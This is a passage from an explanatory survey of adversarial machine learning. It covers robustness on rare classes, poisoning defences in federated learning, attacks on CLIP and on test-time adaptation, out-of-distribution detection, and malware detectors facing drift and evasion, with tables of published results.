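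They also tried giving the weaker classes more weight during training. This narrowed the differences between classes but lowered overall accuracy or robustness. *GF-Score* (2026), a method for measuring these differences without running attacks, lists many later attempts to reduce them, including reweighting classes and giving each class its own attack strength. Researchers were still publishing new methods in 2026, which suggests that none had settled the problem.

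### Adversarial training on long-tailed data

When some classes are rare, the common classes dominate the average loss in adversarial training, as they do in ordinary training. The simulated attacks also target a model that already favours the common classes, which can strengthen that bias.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution*, made the first systematic study of this combination. They found that adding existing methods for long-tailed data made it relatively easy to improve clean accuracy. Robust accuracy was harder to improve, and some apparent gains disappeared under more reliable attacks. Their method, RoBal, changes how the final layer compares classes and corrects for class imbalance in two stages.

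Yue and colleagues analysed RoBal's components in *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) and identified one, a balanced loss, as critical. This loss builds the prior correction for class shares into training. According to *TAET* (2025), a simpler method based on it matched RoBal while using much less time and memory. Yue and colleagues also found that data augmentation improved robustness, and their experiments suggested that it did so by making the examples more varied.

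*Taming the Long Tail* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RobustLT, one of two methods from that year that adjust the adversarial part of training. RobustLT uses larger perturbations for rare classes and smaller ones for common classes. Altered examples of a rare class then reach further towards the common classes, so the model has to move the rare class's boundary outwards to label them correctly. On a version of CIFAR-10 where the largest class is 50 times the size of the smallest, one setting of the formula changes the usual perturbation limit of 8 steps to 4 for the most common class and about 16 for the rarest.

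*Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Min and colleagues, 2026) presents CGRm, a method that attacks the model every ten rounds of training and records which classes fail and also which classes they are mistaken for. It gives the failing classes more weight and enforces a wider margin between the pairs that the model confuses most.

The table gives their results for a ResNet on the same version of CIFAR-10, under test attacks of up to 8 steps. The test classes are equal in size, and "rarer classes" means the eight with the fewest training images. AWP is a form of adversarial training that perturbs the model's parameters as well as its inputs.

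| Training method | Clean, all | Clean, rarer classes | Robust, all | Robust, rarer classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 56.3% | 46.3% | 26.3% | 13.2% |
| Standard with RobustLT | 56.7% | 46.8% | 30.9% | 18.6% |
| Standard with CGRm | 71.8% | 68.2% | 35.3% | 27.9% |
| Balanced loss (2024) | 70.0% | 64.4% | 32.0% | 22.8% |
| RoBal (2021) | 72.4% | 68.1% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
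| AWP | 48.0% | 35.7% | 31.5% | 17.8% |
| AWP with RobustLT | 57.7% | 44.4% | 36.7% | 27.1% |
| AWP with CGRm | 68.2% | 64.7% | 40.7% | 36.4% |

Replacing standard adversarial training with AWP raises average robust accuracy by five points but lowers clean accuracy on the rarer classes by more than ten. A developer who looked only at average robust accuracy would miss this loss. Rebalancing recovers the lost accuracy and also improves robustness, so the trade-off is partly avoidable. But the best method still fails on more than six in ten attacked images from the rarer classes.

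How much progress there has been since 2021 depends on which methods are compared. With standard adversarial training, CGRm is only about one point better than RoBal on the rarer classes under attack. The larger gains come from combining CGRm with AWP, but they shrink under AutoAttack, a stronger test. On a wider network, AWP with CGRm beat AWP with RobustLT on the rarer classes by 10.7 points in the usual test, but by just under six points under AutoAttack.

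Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of CGRm one at a time, using TRADES as the underlying method. Without the correction for class shares, clean accuracy on the rarer classes fell from 62.4% to 45.6% and robust accuracy from 27.1% to 20.5%, so an ordinary remedy for imbalance contributed a good deal to protection against attacks. Removing the extra margins raised average robust accuracy slightly, from 34.9% to 35.4%, but lowered it on the rarer classes from 27.1% to 24.6%. Someone tuning the method for average robust accuracy would therefore have removed the margins, even though they helped the rarer classes.

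Some of the eight "rarer" classes in these experiments are hardly rare, since the largest has about 42% as many training images as the most common class. The results also don't include ordinarily trained models, so they can't show how much of the weakness on rare classes comes from adversarial training rather than the skewed data.

Xian, Yang and Yu (2026) show in *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* how misleading a headline figure can be. Their method discourages simulated attacks from straying too far from what is typical of a class, and spreads the classes more evenly in the network's internal representation. They tested it on a version of CIFAR-100 whose largest class is 100 times the size of its smallest.

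| | Standard adversarial training | Xian and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, overall | 55.3% | 62.3% |
| Clean accuracy, average of classes | 39.8% | 51.8% |
| Robust accuracy, overall | 24.6% | 34.6% |
| Robust accuracy, average of classes | 15.6% | 27.4% |
| Robust accuracy, rare classes | 11.2% | 20.0% |

The new method was better on every measure, but its robust accuracy on rare classes was still well below its overall robust accuracy. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Zhao and colleagues. Xian and colleagues report 29.1% overall robust accuracy for RoBal on this dataset, whereas Zhao and colleagues report 18.0% on a much less skewed version, which should have been easier. Different mixes of classes in the test sets may explain part of the gap, but Xian and colleagues' average over classes, 20.6%, is also higher than 18.0%.

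### Filters that discard honest but unusual data

Defences against poisoning can harm rare classes more directly, by removing their data. Many of these defences assume that most contributors are honest and resemble one another, so they look for training data that differ from the rest. Honest data from a rare group also differ, so the defences can flag them too.

Suppose an app store has 1,000 malicious apps in its training data and removes the 50 that least resemble the others. This could delete all 20 apps of a rare family, and the store might not notice, because such a small family barely affects overall recall.

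The same problem arises in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model. Each device computes an update from its own data and sends only the update to a server. If the server averages the updates, one attacker can distort the result by sending an extreme value. The server can prevent this by taking the median of each parameter's updates instead.

Suppose 25 honest phones take part in training, and five of them have encountered a rare malware family. For a parameter that helps to recognise this family, those five send an update of 1 and the other 20 send 0. Averaging the updates gives 0.2, so the model starts to learn about the family. Taking the median, as a defence against attackers, gives 0, so the five phones' updates have no effect and the model learns nothing about the family, however many rounds the training lasts.

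As a remedy, *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy et al., 2020) proposes that the server sort the updates at random into small buckets and average the updates in each bucket. ("Byzantine" participants are ones that may send anything.) The server then applies the median or another robust rule to these averages. Since each average mixes several participants' updates, the averages differ less from one another than the original updates did.

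With five buckets of five phones, the median of the bucket averages in the example is 0.2 in about 95% of random groupings, the same as the plain average. In the other 5%, the five phones fall into only one or two buckets, and the median is 0. The server can draw new groups every round, so the model would still learn about the family over time.

Bucketing makes the system easier to attack, because a single attacker can corrupt the average of a whole bucket. Three attackers in different buckets would control three of the five averages, and therefore the median. Without bucketing, the median of all 25 updates stays within the range of the honest ones even with 12 attackers. Smaller buckets would be safer but mix the updates less.

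Longer training doesn't remove the conflict. In Karimireddy and colleagues' analysis, the bound on how far training can end from a solution includes a term proportional to δζ², where δ is the share of attackers and ζ² measures how much honest participants' updates differ. This term does not shrink with additional rounds. The more varied the honest data, the more damage a given share of attackers may do, because attacks are harder to distinguish from unusual participants. Bucketing would not help in the example if only one of the 25 phones had encountered the rare family, because four of the five averages would be 0, and so would the median.

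## What remedies for shift and imbalance leave exposed

Remedies for natural distribution shift and structural class imbalance rarely stop an attacker. Some leave the model as easy to attack as before, and others introduce new vulnerabilities. A few also interfere with each other even without an attack, because many methods for handling shift assume that every class appears regularly.

### Broad pretraining

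CLIP-type models handle natural shifts far better than older image classifiers, but without special training they have almost no resistance to attacks. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked a small version of CLIP by changing each colour value by at most one step out of 255. Accuracy fell from 59.8% to 1.1% on ImageNet, and from an average of 41.9% to 2.9% on four shifted test sets. On 14 other datasets, AutoAttack cut average accuracy from 62.0% to 0.05%.

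In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) attacked larger models with changes of up to four steps. TeCoA is a version of CLIP given a short round of adversarial training on ImageNet. ΔCLIP, the team's own model, was trained adversarially from the start on a large web collection. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Images | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Sketch |
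|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Unaltered | 76.6 | 70.9 | 71.7 | 77.5 | 89.1 | 61.0 |
| CLIP | Attacked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TeCoA | Unaltered | 74.9 | 64.1 | 39.6 | 19.8 | 74.4 | 54.2 |
| TeCoA | Attacked | 42.5 | 30.6 | 13.1 | 3.0 | 41.9 | 34.3 |
| ΔCLIP | Unaltered | 74.8 | 66.7 | 63.3 | 46.1 | 91.3 | 68.3 |
| ΔCLIP | Attacked | 60.0 | 49.4 | 42.9 | 21.6 | 81.5 | 57.4 |

Web images can prepare a model for sketches and paintings, but not for an attacker's changes, which depend on the finished model's parameters.

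More data helps somewhat against cruder disturbances. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models, including SigLIP 2, with masks, noise, style changes and similar alterations. On their fitted curve, the share of successful attacks falls from about 36% at 1.2 million training images to 23% at 22 billion. Some of that gain may come from model size, because the models trained on more data also tended to be larger. These attacks didn't search for the worst change to each image, so the results are weak evidence of how SigLIP 2 would do under the attacks in the table.

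Adding adversarial protection after broad pretraining can undo part of what the pretraining achieved. TeCoA lowered the accuracy of a CLIP model by less than a point on ImageNet, from 75.5%, but by 29 points on ObjectNet, from 68.9%. A developer who checked only ImageNet would see almost no loss. Xing and colleagues found the same pattern with another method, which raised clean accuracy on ImageNet from 59.8% to 61.7% but lowered it on ObjectNet from 33.3% to 21.5%. They suspect that the model had partly memorised ImageNet.

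ΔCLIP avoids much of this loss, but it is a larger model trained on different data, so the comparison isn't exact. Wang and colleagues estimate that adversarial training often requires five to ten times as much computation.

Xing and colleagues' results also show why the choice of attack matters. One earlier defence averaged 37.9% under a standard attack and 0.07% under AutoAttack.

Broad pretraining alone therefore leaves the threat from attackers largely unchanged. It can also spread a weakness, because many products use the same public model. CLIP supplies the visual part of chat systems such as LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, and an attacker can download and study it.

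### How test-time adaptation works

A common version of test-time adaptation for image classifiers works as follows:

1. The system collects a batch of inputs, say 200 images.
2. At certain layers, the network computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each feature over the batch. It replaces each value z with (z − μ) / σ. An ordinary network uses the mean and standard deviation from training here.
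3. Some methods then update a few parameters to make the model more confident. One of them, Tent, lowers the average entropy of the predictions, which is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly over the classes.
4. The updated model labels the batch, and the next batch starts from the updated parameters.

Step 2 can undo a simple shift. If fog raises a feature by the same amount in every image, subtracting the batch mean removes the effect. Step 3 helps if the model's top predictions are mostly right.

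Koziak and Guo (2026), in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, measured the benefit and the risk on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained models on three of these styles and tested them on the fourth. For the attack, they changed each colour value in every test image by up to eight steps, using a different model to compute the changes. The table shows results averaged over the four styles.

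| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 80.1% | 37.6% |
| Adversarial training, no adaptation | 58.1% | 57.8% |
| Tent | 85.4% | 27.8% |
| Tent with JPEG compression | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Tent with Koziak and Guo's defence | 84.6% | 79.8% |

Tent raised clean accuracy in all four styles, but under attack it did worse than no adaptation in every style except cartoons.

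Koziak and Guo's defence makes four randomly altered copies of each image and compares the network's internal features for all five versions. It drops the version that agrees least with the rest and averages the predictions for the other four. The defence works very well against an attacker who doesn't know about it, but simple JPEG compression achieves most of the same gain. The protection collapsed when Koziak and Guo tried an attack that accounted for the random alterations.

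### Malicious inputs that change other people's results

An ordinary classifier labels each input separately. With adaptation, each label also depends on the rest of the batch, so an attacker can change the label of an image that someone else submitted.

Suppose one feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among the harmless images, and the model's answer depends on whether the normalised value is positive. A user submits an image with a value of 0.5. An attacker controls ten of the 200 images in the batch and gives each a value of 20. This raises the batch mean to 1 and the standard deviation to about 4.5. The normalised value of the user's image becomes (0.5 − 1) / 4.5, or about −0.11, which changes the model's answer without any change to the image.

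Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, showed that this attack works on real networks. In each trial, they picked a harmless image at random and tried to make the model assign it a particular wrong label. With ten malicious images in a batch of 200 from ImageNet-C, they succeeded in 93% to 99% of trials, depending on which of six adaptation methods the model used. With five, they succeeded in 58% to 81%. On the corrupted version of CIFAR-10, they needed 40 malicious images to succeed in 83% to 93% of trials.

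They could also damage the whole batch. When the model adapted only its normalisation, 20 malicious images raised the error rate on the harmless ImageNet-C images from 47.8% to 79.0%.

Their attacker knew the model's parameters and could see the other images in the batch, which are strong assumptions, but did not have to tamper with the training data. Adaptation makes a deployed model learn from the inputs it receives, which exposes it to something close to poisoning.

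Wu and colleagues first tried starting from an adversarially trained model. This cut the attack's success rate by about 80% with eight malicious images, but attacks with 32 still succeeded in over 70% of trials. They also mixed the batch statistics with those from training, which an attacker can't change. Giving the training statistics a weight of 60% would lower the shifted mean in the example above from 1 to 0.4, and the user's image would keep its label. An attacker who doubled the malicious values would flip the label again. In experiments, combining this weighting with an adversarially trained model reduced the success rate to about 20% with 20 malicious images. Accuracy on corrupted images suffered only when the weight went above 60%. Wu and colleagues say that these measures do not fully solve the problem and that more malicious inputs may still defeat them.

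*Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes a newer attack that needs less knowledge. It assumes an attacker who has the original public model but can't see other users' inputs and doesn't know how the system adapts. The attack aims to change the label only on images that carry a chosen trigger. On ImageNet-C, it succeeded on 88% to 97% of these images, depending on the trigger and the adaptation method.

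This attack hardly changed the shares of the predicted labels, so a developer who monitored them would see little sign of it. Replacing the batch mean with the median, a defence designed for malicious inputs, left the attack with a success rate of about 80% on the benchmark where the defence was tested. Averaging the model's parameters over time cut the rate to about 13%, but a simple change to the attack raised it again to 41%.

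Test-time adaptation therefore adds a weakness that a fixed model doesn't have. A developer could block this route between customers by processing each customer's inputs separately, but the batches would be smaller and their statistics noisier.

### When one class fills the batch

Adaptation can also go wrong without an attacker. Suppose a feature averages −1 for cats and +1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class, and the model answers "dog" if the normalised value is positive, meaning that the feature is above the batch mean. In a batch with equal numbers of each, the mean is 0 and the model mislabels about 2% of the dogs. At a dog show, where every photograph is of a dog, the mean is 1 and the model labels half the dogs as cats. If 90% of the photographs are of dogs, the mean is 0.8 and the model mislabels about 34% of the dogs.

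*NOTE* (2022) describes this failure in streams where similar inputs arrive together. Normalisation can remove the content that distinguishes the classes, as it does here. Class skew can also misdirect the update that raises confidence, which favours certainty whether or not the answer is right. A model that gives every input the same label with complete confidence has zero entropy. *Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios* (2023) warns that continued learning from such a stream makes adaptation ineffective and increases the risk that the model will collapse.

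Structural class imbalance can make this problem permanent. Suppose an app store resampled its training data so that half the apps were malicious, and its filter has the same simple structure, with harmless apps averaging −1 and malicious ones +1. If only 1% of the apps in use are malicious, the batch mean is −0.98, and the filter flags about 48% of the harmless apps. Without adaptation it would flag about 2%. The resampling and the adaptation might each be reasonable alone, but together they ruin the filter. (A filter trained on data with 1% malware would not have this problem, because its normal batches would already look like its training data.)

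Both papers propose a two-part remedy. The first part makes normalisation depend less on the current batch. For example, the 2023 method keeps long-run statistics that start from the training values. The second part stores a class-balanced selection of recent inputs and adapts the model on it. True labels are unavailable, so *NOTE* balances the selection by the model's own predictions. If the model misclassifies most members of a rare class, the selection will still contain few of them.

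Balancing may also help an attacker. If 1% of recent inputs carry the label "malicious" and fill half of the stored selection, each has 99 times as much influence on the model as an input with the label "harmless". An attacker whose inputs receive the "malicious" label would need few submissions to affect the adaptation. Koziak and Guo note that methods of this kind mostly address correlated or noisy streams, and that fewer studies address malicious ones.

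### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector is meant to identify inputs that belong to none of the classes a model was trained on, so that the system can reject them or pass them to a person. A simple detector rejects an input if the classifier gives no class a probability of at least, say, 90%. Others measure how far the input lies from the training examples in the network's internal representation.

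Confidence-based detectors tend to reject rare classes that the model knows. Suppose a wildlife app knows two species, one making up 99% of its photographs and the other 1%, and its detector accepts a photograph only if one species has a probability of at least 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. The detector accepts a photograph as the rare species only if its features are at least 9 × 99 = 891 times as typical of that species as of the common one. To be accepted as the common species, a photograph needs features only 9 / 99 = 1/11 as typical of that species as of the rare one. If the features are 500 times as typical of the rare species as of the common one, the rare species gets a probability of about 83%, so the detector rejects the photograph as unfamiliar. That probability may be accurate, but it reflects uncertainty between two known species, not evidence of an unknown one.

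The prior correction described earlier removes this asymmetry, because both species then need a factor of 9, but it can't make up for a shortage of examples. With only a few photographs of the rare species, a distance-based detector can't reliably estimate how much the species varies, so an unusual specimen may lie as far from the training examples as a new species does.

An overall rejection rate can hide how often a detector rejects rare species. Suppose that, of 1,000 photographs, 980 show common species, ten show rare ones and ten show species the model has never seen. A detector that rejects 2% of the common, half of the rare and 80% of the unknown photographs rejects about 25 of the 990 that show known species. That rate of 2.5% looks fine, but breaking it down by species would show that half of the rare photographs were rejected.

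Deliberate evasion is harder still, because an attacker can raise the classifier's confidence while changing the label. In the earlier example of a linear classifier with 10,000 inputs, an attacker moved an image's score from 3 to −7. With the usual conversion from scores to probabilities, the classifier was 95% confident in the right label for the original image and 99.9% confident in the wrong label for the altered one. A detector with a confidence threshold of 97% would reject the original and accept the altered image.

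The attack by Nguyen and Nguyen had a similar effect on real networks. Their malicious inputs had lower entropy than harmless ones, so filters that discard uncertain inputs did not remove them. Two of the adaptation methods they attacked already use such a filter, and the attack still succeeded on 76% to 97% of the triggered images across three benchmarks. This evidence covers only entropy filters used during adaptation. Distance-based detectors may do better, although an attacker who knows the distance measure can also try to keep that distance low.

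Out-of-distribution detection leaves evasion largely unsolved, and it makes things worse for rare classes unless the developer sets and checks the threshold separately for each class.

### Corrections tuned to the wrong class shares

A correction for class imbalance depends on how common each class is, so it can become harmful when that changes. Suppose an app filter gives each app a suspicion score. The scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 for harmless apps and 2 for malicious ones, and a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A miss is as bad as ten false alarms. If π is the share of malware, the store should flag an app when its score is at least

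(1 − π) / (10π)

times as common among malicious apps as among harmless ones. With 1% malware this ratio is 9.9, which puts the threshold at a score of 2.15. With 10% malware it is 0.9, and the threshold is 0.95. The table counts the harm per 10,000 apps, with one false alarm as the unit.

| Filter | Recall | False-positive rate | Harm at 1% malware | Harm at 10% malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to 1% malware | 44.2% | 1.6% | 716 | 5,724 |
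| Tuned to 10% malware | 85.4% | 17.2% | 1,846 | 3,008 |
| Passes every app | 0% | 0% | 1,000 | 10,000 |

If malware falls from 10% to 1% and the store keeps its old threshold, the filter does nearly twice as much harm as having no filter. The prior correction, which treats the classes as equally common, would put the threshold at 1.00, so it would cause almost the same problem. If malware surges instead, a filter tuned for 1% malware misses more than half of it.

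The store can estimate the new share of malware from how many apps the filter flags, as described earlier, and move the threshold. If it does this automatically, attackers can manipulate the threshold through the apps they upload. Suppose the store normally receives 10,000 apps a month, 1,000 of them malicious. Someone who uploads another 90,000 harmless apps lowers the share of malware from 10% to 1%. The store then raises its threshold, and the filter's recall on the same 1,000 malicious apps drops from 85% to 44%.

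Moving the threshold also changes how much malware gets through by ordinary evasion. If malware authors can lower an app's score by 0.5, recall falls from 44% to 26% at the higher threshold and from 85% to 71% at the lower one. The lower threshold catches more disguised malware because it flags more apps overall, including about eleven times as many harmless ones, but malware authors can still lower scores by the same amount.

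The effect of rebalancing alone on a neural network's robust accuracy is less clear. The correction for class shares helped the rarer classes in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, but they used adversarial training throughout. Rebalancing may achieve very little in an ordinarily trained network, because such a network can have no robust accuracy to redistribute among classes. The one Xu, Liu and colleagues tested got every image wrong under attack.

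## Malware detectors, which face all three

Malware detectors have to cope with rare classes, changing software and attackers at the same time. Malicious apps are a minority, making up about 10% of one recent dataset built to be realistic. Malware also changes quickly. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) used Windows malware from 2024 in which 27% to 50% of each month's families had not appeared the month before. Malware authors also have a reason to adapt, because they lose money when a detector catches their programs.

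Malware researchers call any change over time "drift", which can include covariate, label and concept shift. Some drift is natural, as when a new version of Android changes how harmless apps work, and some is a response to detectors. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *REPLICANT* that malware authors keep adapting to avoid detection, so drift and evasion partly overlap. The response test can't separate natural drift from evasion in an old collection of apps, because the collection records what each author released but not why.

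A test on old data includes some evasion, because malware from 2022 reflects whatever its developers did to get past the detectors of that time. A new detector would probably face more evasion once deployed. Tests also miss some evasion because of how the data is labeled. Researchers usually label an app as malicious if enough antivirus programs flag it, so malware that evaded all of them enters the dataset as harmless.

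### TESSERACT and inflated results

By 2019, so many papers reported near-perfect scores that Android malware detection looked like a solved problem. TESSERACT, a testing framework published that year, showed that it was not. According to McFadden, Kan and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of "TESSERACT"*, earlier scores of up to 99% were often inflated. The framework enforces three rules:

- Every training app must be older than every test app.
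- Within each test period, harmless and malicious apps must come from the same stretch of time.
- The share of malware in the test data must be close to its share in the wild.

Breaking the first rule lets a detector learn from later data, such as malware families that did not exist at the time it is supposed to represent. Breaking the second can let it score well just by recognising an app's age, for example if the harmless apps date from 2015 and the malicious ones from 2018.

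The third rule matters because of the base-rate effect on precision. Papers on malware often report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The app filter from earlier sections has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Its F1 is 94% if half the test apps are malicious, 90% if a tenth are, and 62% if one in a hundred is. A researcher could therefore raise the score by 32 points just by adding malware to the test set.

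TESSERACT also provides a measure of performance over time, called area under time (AUT). With N test periods and a score P_k in period k,

AUT = [1 / (N − 1)] × Σ (P_k + P_(k+1)) / 2

where the sum runs over neighbouring periods. If a detector's F1 is 80%, 60%, 40% and 30% in four successive periods, its AUT is (70 + 50 + 35) / 3, or about 52%. Like any average, AUT hides the path. A detector that stays at 50% and one that falls steadily from 90% to 10% have the same AUT.

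The three rules deal with shift and imbalance but not with attackers.

### The ELSA competition

The European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA), an EU project, ran a competition for Android malware detectors at a conference in 2025. Its organisers, Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues, describe decay over time and evasion as separate problems and tested them separately. Two tracks measured resistance to attacks, one on the features a detector reads and the other on the app files themselves. A third track used TESSERACT to measure performance on newer apps. The rules allowed detectors in the two attack tracks to flag at most 1% of a set of harmless apps, but they state no such limit for the third track.

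Five detectors qualified. Wizwand's *Malware Detection on ELSA-RAMD Track 2*, an online listing of benchmark results, gives these figures for the attack on app files:

| Detector | False-positive rate | Recall, unaltered malware | Recall, attacked malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.36% | 77.3% | 3.8% |
| SVM-CB | 0.82% | 75.4% | 4.9% |
| SecSVM | 0.44% | 75.4% | 11.7% |
| C-PCT | 0.40% | 59.2% | 35.8% |
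| DeepTrust | 0.98% | 78.3% | 77.7% |

Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) designed SVM-CB to withstand drift by limiting the influence of features that are unstable over time. It scored 76.0% on the drift track (AUT of F1), but under attack it did hardly better than DREBIN, a standard detector from 2014.

The winner, DeepTrust, passes each app through a sequence of differently trained neural networks until one of them can decide. Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025) report in *DeepTrust* that it beat the next-best entry by "up to 217%" under this kind of attack. That matches the table if it means that DeepTrust's recall was 2.17 times the runner-up's. DeepTrust also used nearly all of its false-positive allowance, while DREBIN used about a third. DREBIN could have caught more malware with a lower threshold, though probably not enough to close the 74-point gap.

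A more serious limit is that the organisers tested every entrant with their standard attack. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues attribute DeepTrust's robustness to decisions that are hard for an attacker to predict. Like the image defences described earlier, DeepTrust needs to be tested against adaptive attacks before anyone can rely on the 77.7%.

The competition's labels also made the task easier than it would be in an app store. ELSA counted an app as malicious if at least ten antivirus programs flagged it and as harmless if none did, and left out the apps in between. McFadden and colleagues' results suggest that the effect of such choices can be large, since the misclassification rate for 2022 malware fell from 63.8% to 46.9% when they required four antivirus programs instead of two to flag an app.

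### Updating and hardening the same detector

Separate tracks can't reveal what happens when a developer tries to fix both problems at once. McFadden and colleagues tested this in August 2026 on 224,965 apps published on Google Play between 2021 and 2024. They used seven types of detector, two training years and ten random repetitions, and followed TESSERACT's rules on dates and class shares. They compared five strategies:

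- **No change:** The detector stays as it was after its first training.
- **Updating:** Each month, the developer obtains labels for 400 new apps about which the detector is uncertain, and retrains it with them. This is called active learning.
- **Hardening:** The detector goes through 15 rounds of adversarial training before release, and then stays fixed.
- **Hardening, then updating:** The developer hardens the detector once and then updates it monthly with ordinary apps.
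- **Updating with attacked samples:** The developer hardens the detector, and at each monthly update also adds altered versions of the newly collected malware. McFadden and colleagues propose this strategy and call it Robust AL.

They measured performance under drift by the AUT of the F1 score, averaged over the two training years. They measured robustness by attack success, the share of malware that the detector would normally catch but that got past it after alteration, also averaged over time. Higher F1 and lower attack success are better. One attacker had full access to the original detector, and the other saw only its verdicts.

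| Strategy | F1 over time | Attack success, full access | Attack success, verdicts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 26.7% | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Updating | 49.8% | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Hardening | 29.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Hardening, then updating | 47.9% | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Updating with attacked samples | 49.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Updating nearly doubled the F1 score but left the detectors almost as easy to attack as before. Hardening stopped almost all of the attacks but hardly helped with drift. When the developer updated a hardened detector with ordinary apps, performance recovered, but attack success rose from 0.1% to 19.4% because the new training data contained no altered malware. Adding altered malware to each update kept 97% of the F1 gain from updating and nearly all of the robustness from hardening.

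In McFadden and colleagues' table, no earlier strategy came close to the best result on both measures. Their claim that no earlier strategy improved both is too strong, because hardening followed by updating beat the unchanged detector on both by a wide margin.

Even the best F1 scores are low. The unchanged detectors averaged 80.4% in their first month of use, while the new strategy scored 49%. Monthly updating with 400 labels therefore recovers less than half of the F1 score lost to drift.

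Hardening had a mixed effect on ordinary performance. It lowered the average F1 from 80.4% to 74.8% in the first month but raised it from 26.7% to 29.5% over the whole period. The altered malware may have helped the detectors recognize some variants that had not yet appeared. However, only four of the seven detector types improved over time.

The near-zero attack figures warrant the most caution, because both attackers learned their strategies in the training period and never adapted to the later detectors. In a separate test, attackers with full access to the hardened detectors succeeded on 9.9% of malware with one method and 16.3% with another. Robustness also depended on the defender anticipating what the attacker could change. When McFadden and colleagues hardened detectors against half of the available kinds of change, attack success was 8.7% if the attacker had the same half and 91.3%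 if the attacker could use all of them. Neither test has been applied to the new strategy over time, so it may need a steady supply of new attacks as well as new apps.

### Attacks on ageing detectors

Drift can also make a detector easier to attack. McFadden and colleagues' verdict-only attack succeeded on 70.0% of malware from the detector's training year, and on 78.7%, 89.4% and 95.4% of malware from the first, second and third years after it. These figures include only malware that every detector caught in its original form, so they exclude malware that drift had already hidden.

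*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (May 2026) studied this over a longer period, using apps from 2008 to 2020. It trained seven types of classifier on one year's apps and attacked them on later years' apps, then measured how far accuracy under attack fell compared with a test on the training year. The fall tended to grow with the gap between training and use, with rank correlations between 0.56 and 0.76 in four settings (1 would mean a longer gap always went with a larger fall).

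The study also tested whether retraining helps. The table shows average results for apps run on real phones. "Declared" features are the permissions and similar properties listed in an app's files, and "behavioural" features are counts of what the app does when it runs. The last column is the share of correct answers that the attack overturned.

| Features | Training data | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked | Overturned |
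|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared | One year | 86.1% | 59.6% | 18.2% |
| Declared | All years so far | 87.4% | 61.5% | 23.6% |
| Declared | Latest three years | 86.0% | 53.0% | 27.8% |
| Behavioural | One year | 78.2% | 77.3% | 0.2% |
| Behavioural | All years so far | 69.3% | 66.6% | 2.6% |
| Behavioural | Latest three years | 68.8% | 67.5% | 1.5% |

The study concludes that retraining on all earlier years reduces the loss of robustness. For declared features, accuracy under attack rose slightly, but the attack also overturned a larger share of correct answers. Retraining on the latest three years barely changed accuracy on unaltered apps but lowered accuracy under attack by 6.6 points, a drop that a developer who tested only unaltered apps would have missed. For behavioural features, retraining lowered both kinds of accuracy.

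This evidence is weaker than McFadden and colleagues' in several ways. The study altered lists of features instead of working apps, and prepared its attacks on a simple substitute model. One of its two attack methods had almost no effect because most of the changes it made were impossible for real features. The low success rates on behavioural features may also reflect a weak attack. Drift also lowers accuracy under attack, so the attacks explain only part of the decline. Of the apps run on real phones, 53% were malicious, far above a realistic share. The study claims only an association between age and vulnerability, not causation.

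### Hardening a detector designed for drift

Li and colleagues studied a Windows detector that already has a defence against drift. Every month it is trained on 500 newly labelled files, with the aim of representing old and new files in the same way so that what it learned from the old ones still applies. They hardened the detector in several ways and tested it over five months of 2024 against two attacks. In the first, the attacker had full knowledge of the model and changed the numbers it receives as input. In the second, the attacker could see only the detector's scores and changed the program files while keeping them working.

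| Defence | Attack success, input values | Attack success, program files | Recall, unaltered malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| Trained on small changes to input values | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| Trained on larger changes to input values | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| Trained on altered new files | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| Trained on altered old and new files | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

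The drift defence alone gave no protection against the first attack. Neither type of hardening reliably protected against the other attack. The difference between 12.9% and 10.2% is small compared with the variation between months.

The results also show that protection learned on old data does not always help with new data. Against small changes to input values, hardening on both old and new files cut attack success to 3.2%, compared with 28.6% with new files alone. Against altered program files, adding old files to the hardening improved protection by less than two points, cut the detector's recall by more than half and increased computation from 0.76 to 18.4 hours a month.

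These figures come from one detector and five monthly tests, with about one malicious file for every two harmless ones. The harmless files had no dates, so Li and colleagues had to assume that harmless software did not change. Without those dates, the test also could not meet TESSERACT's second rule. They measured attack success only on malware that all nine versions of the detector caught, which in one month left 54 files at the strictest setting.

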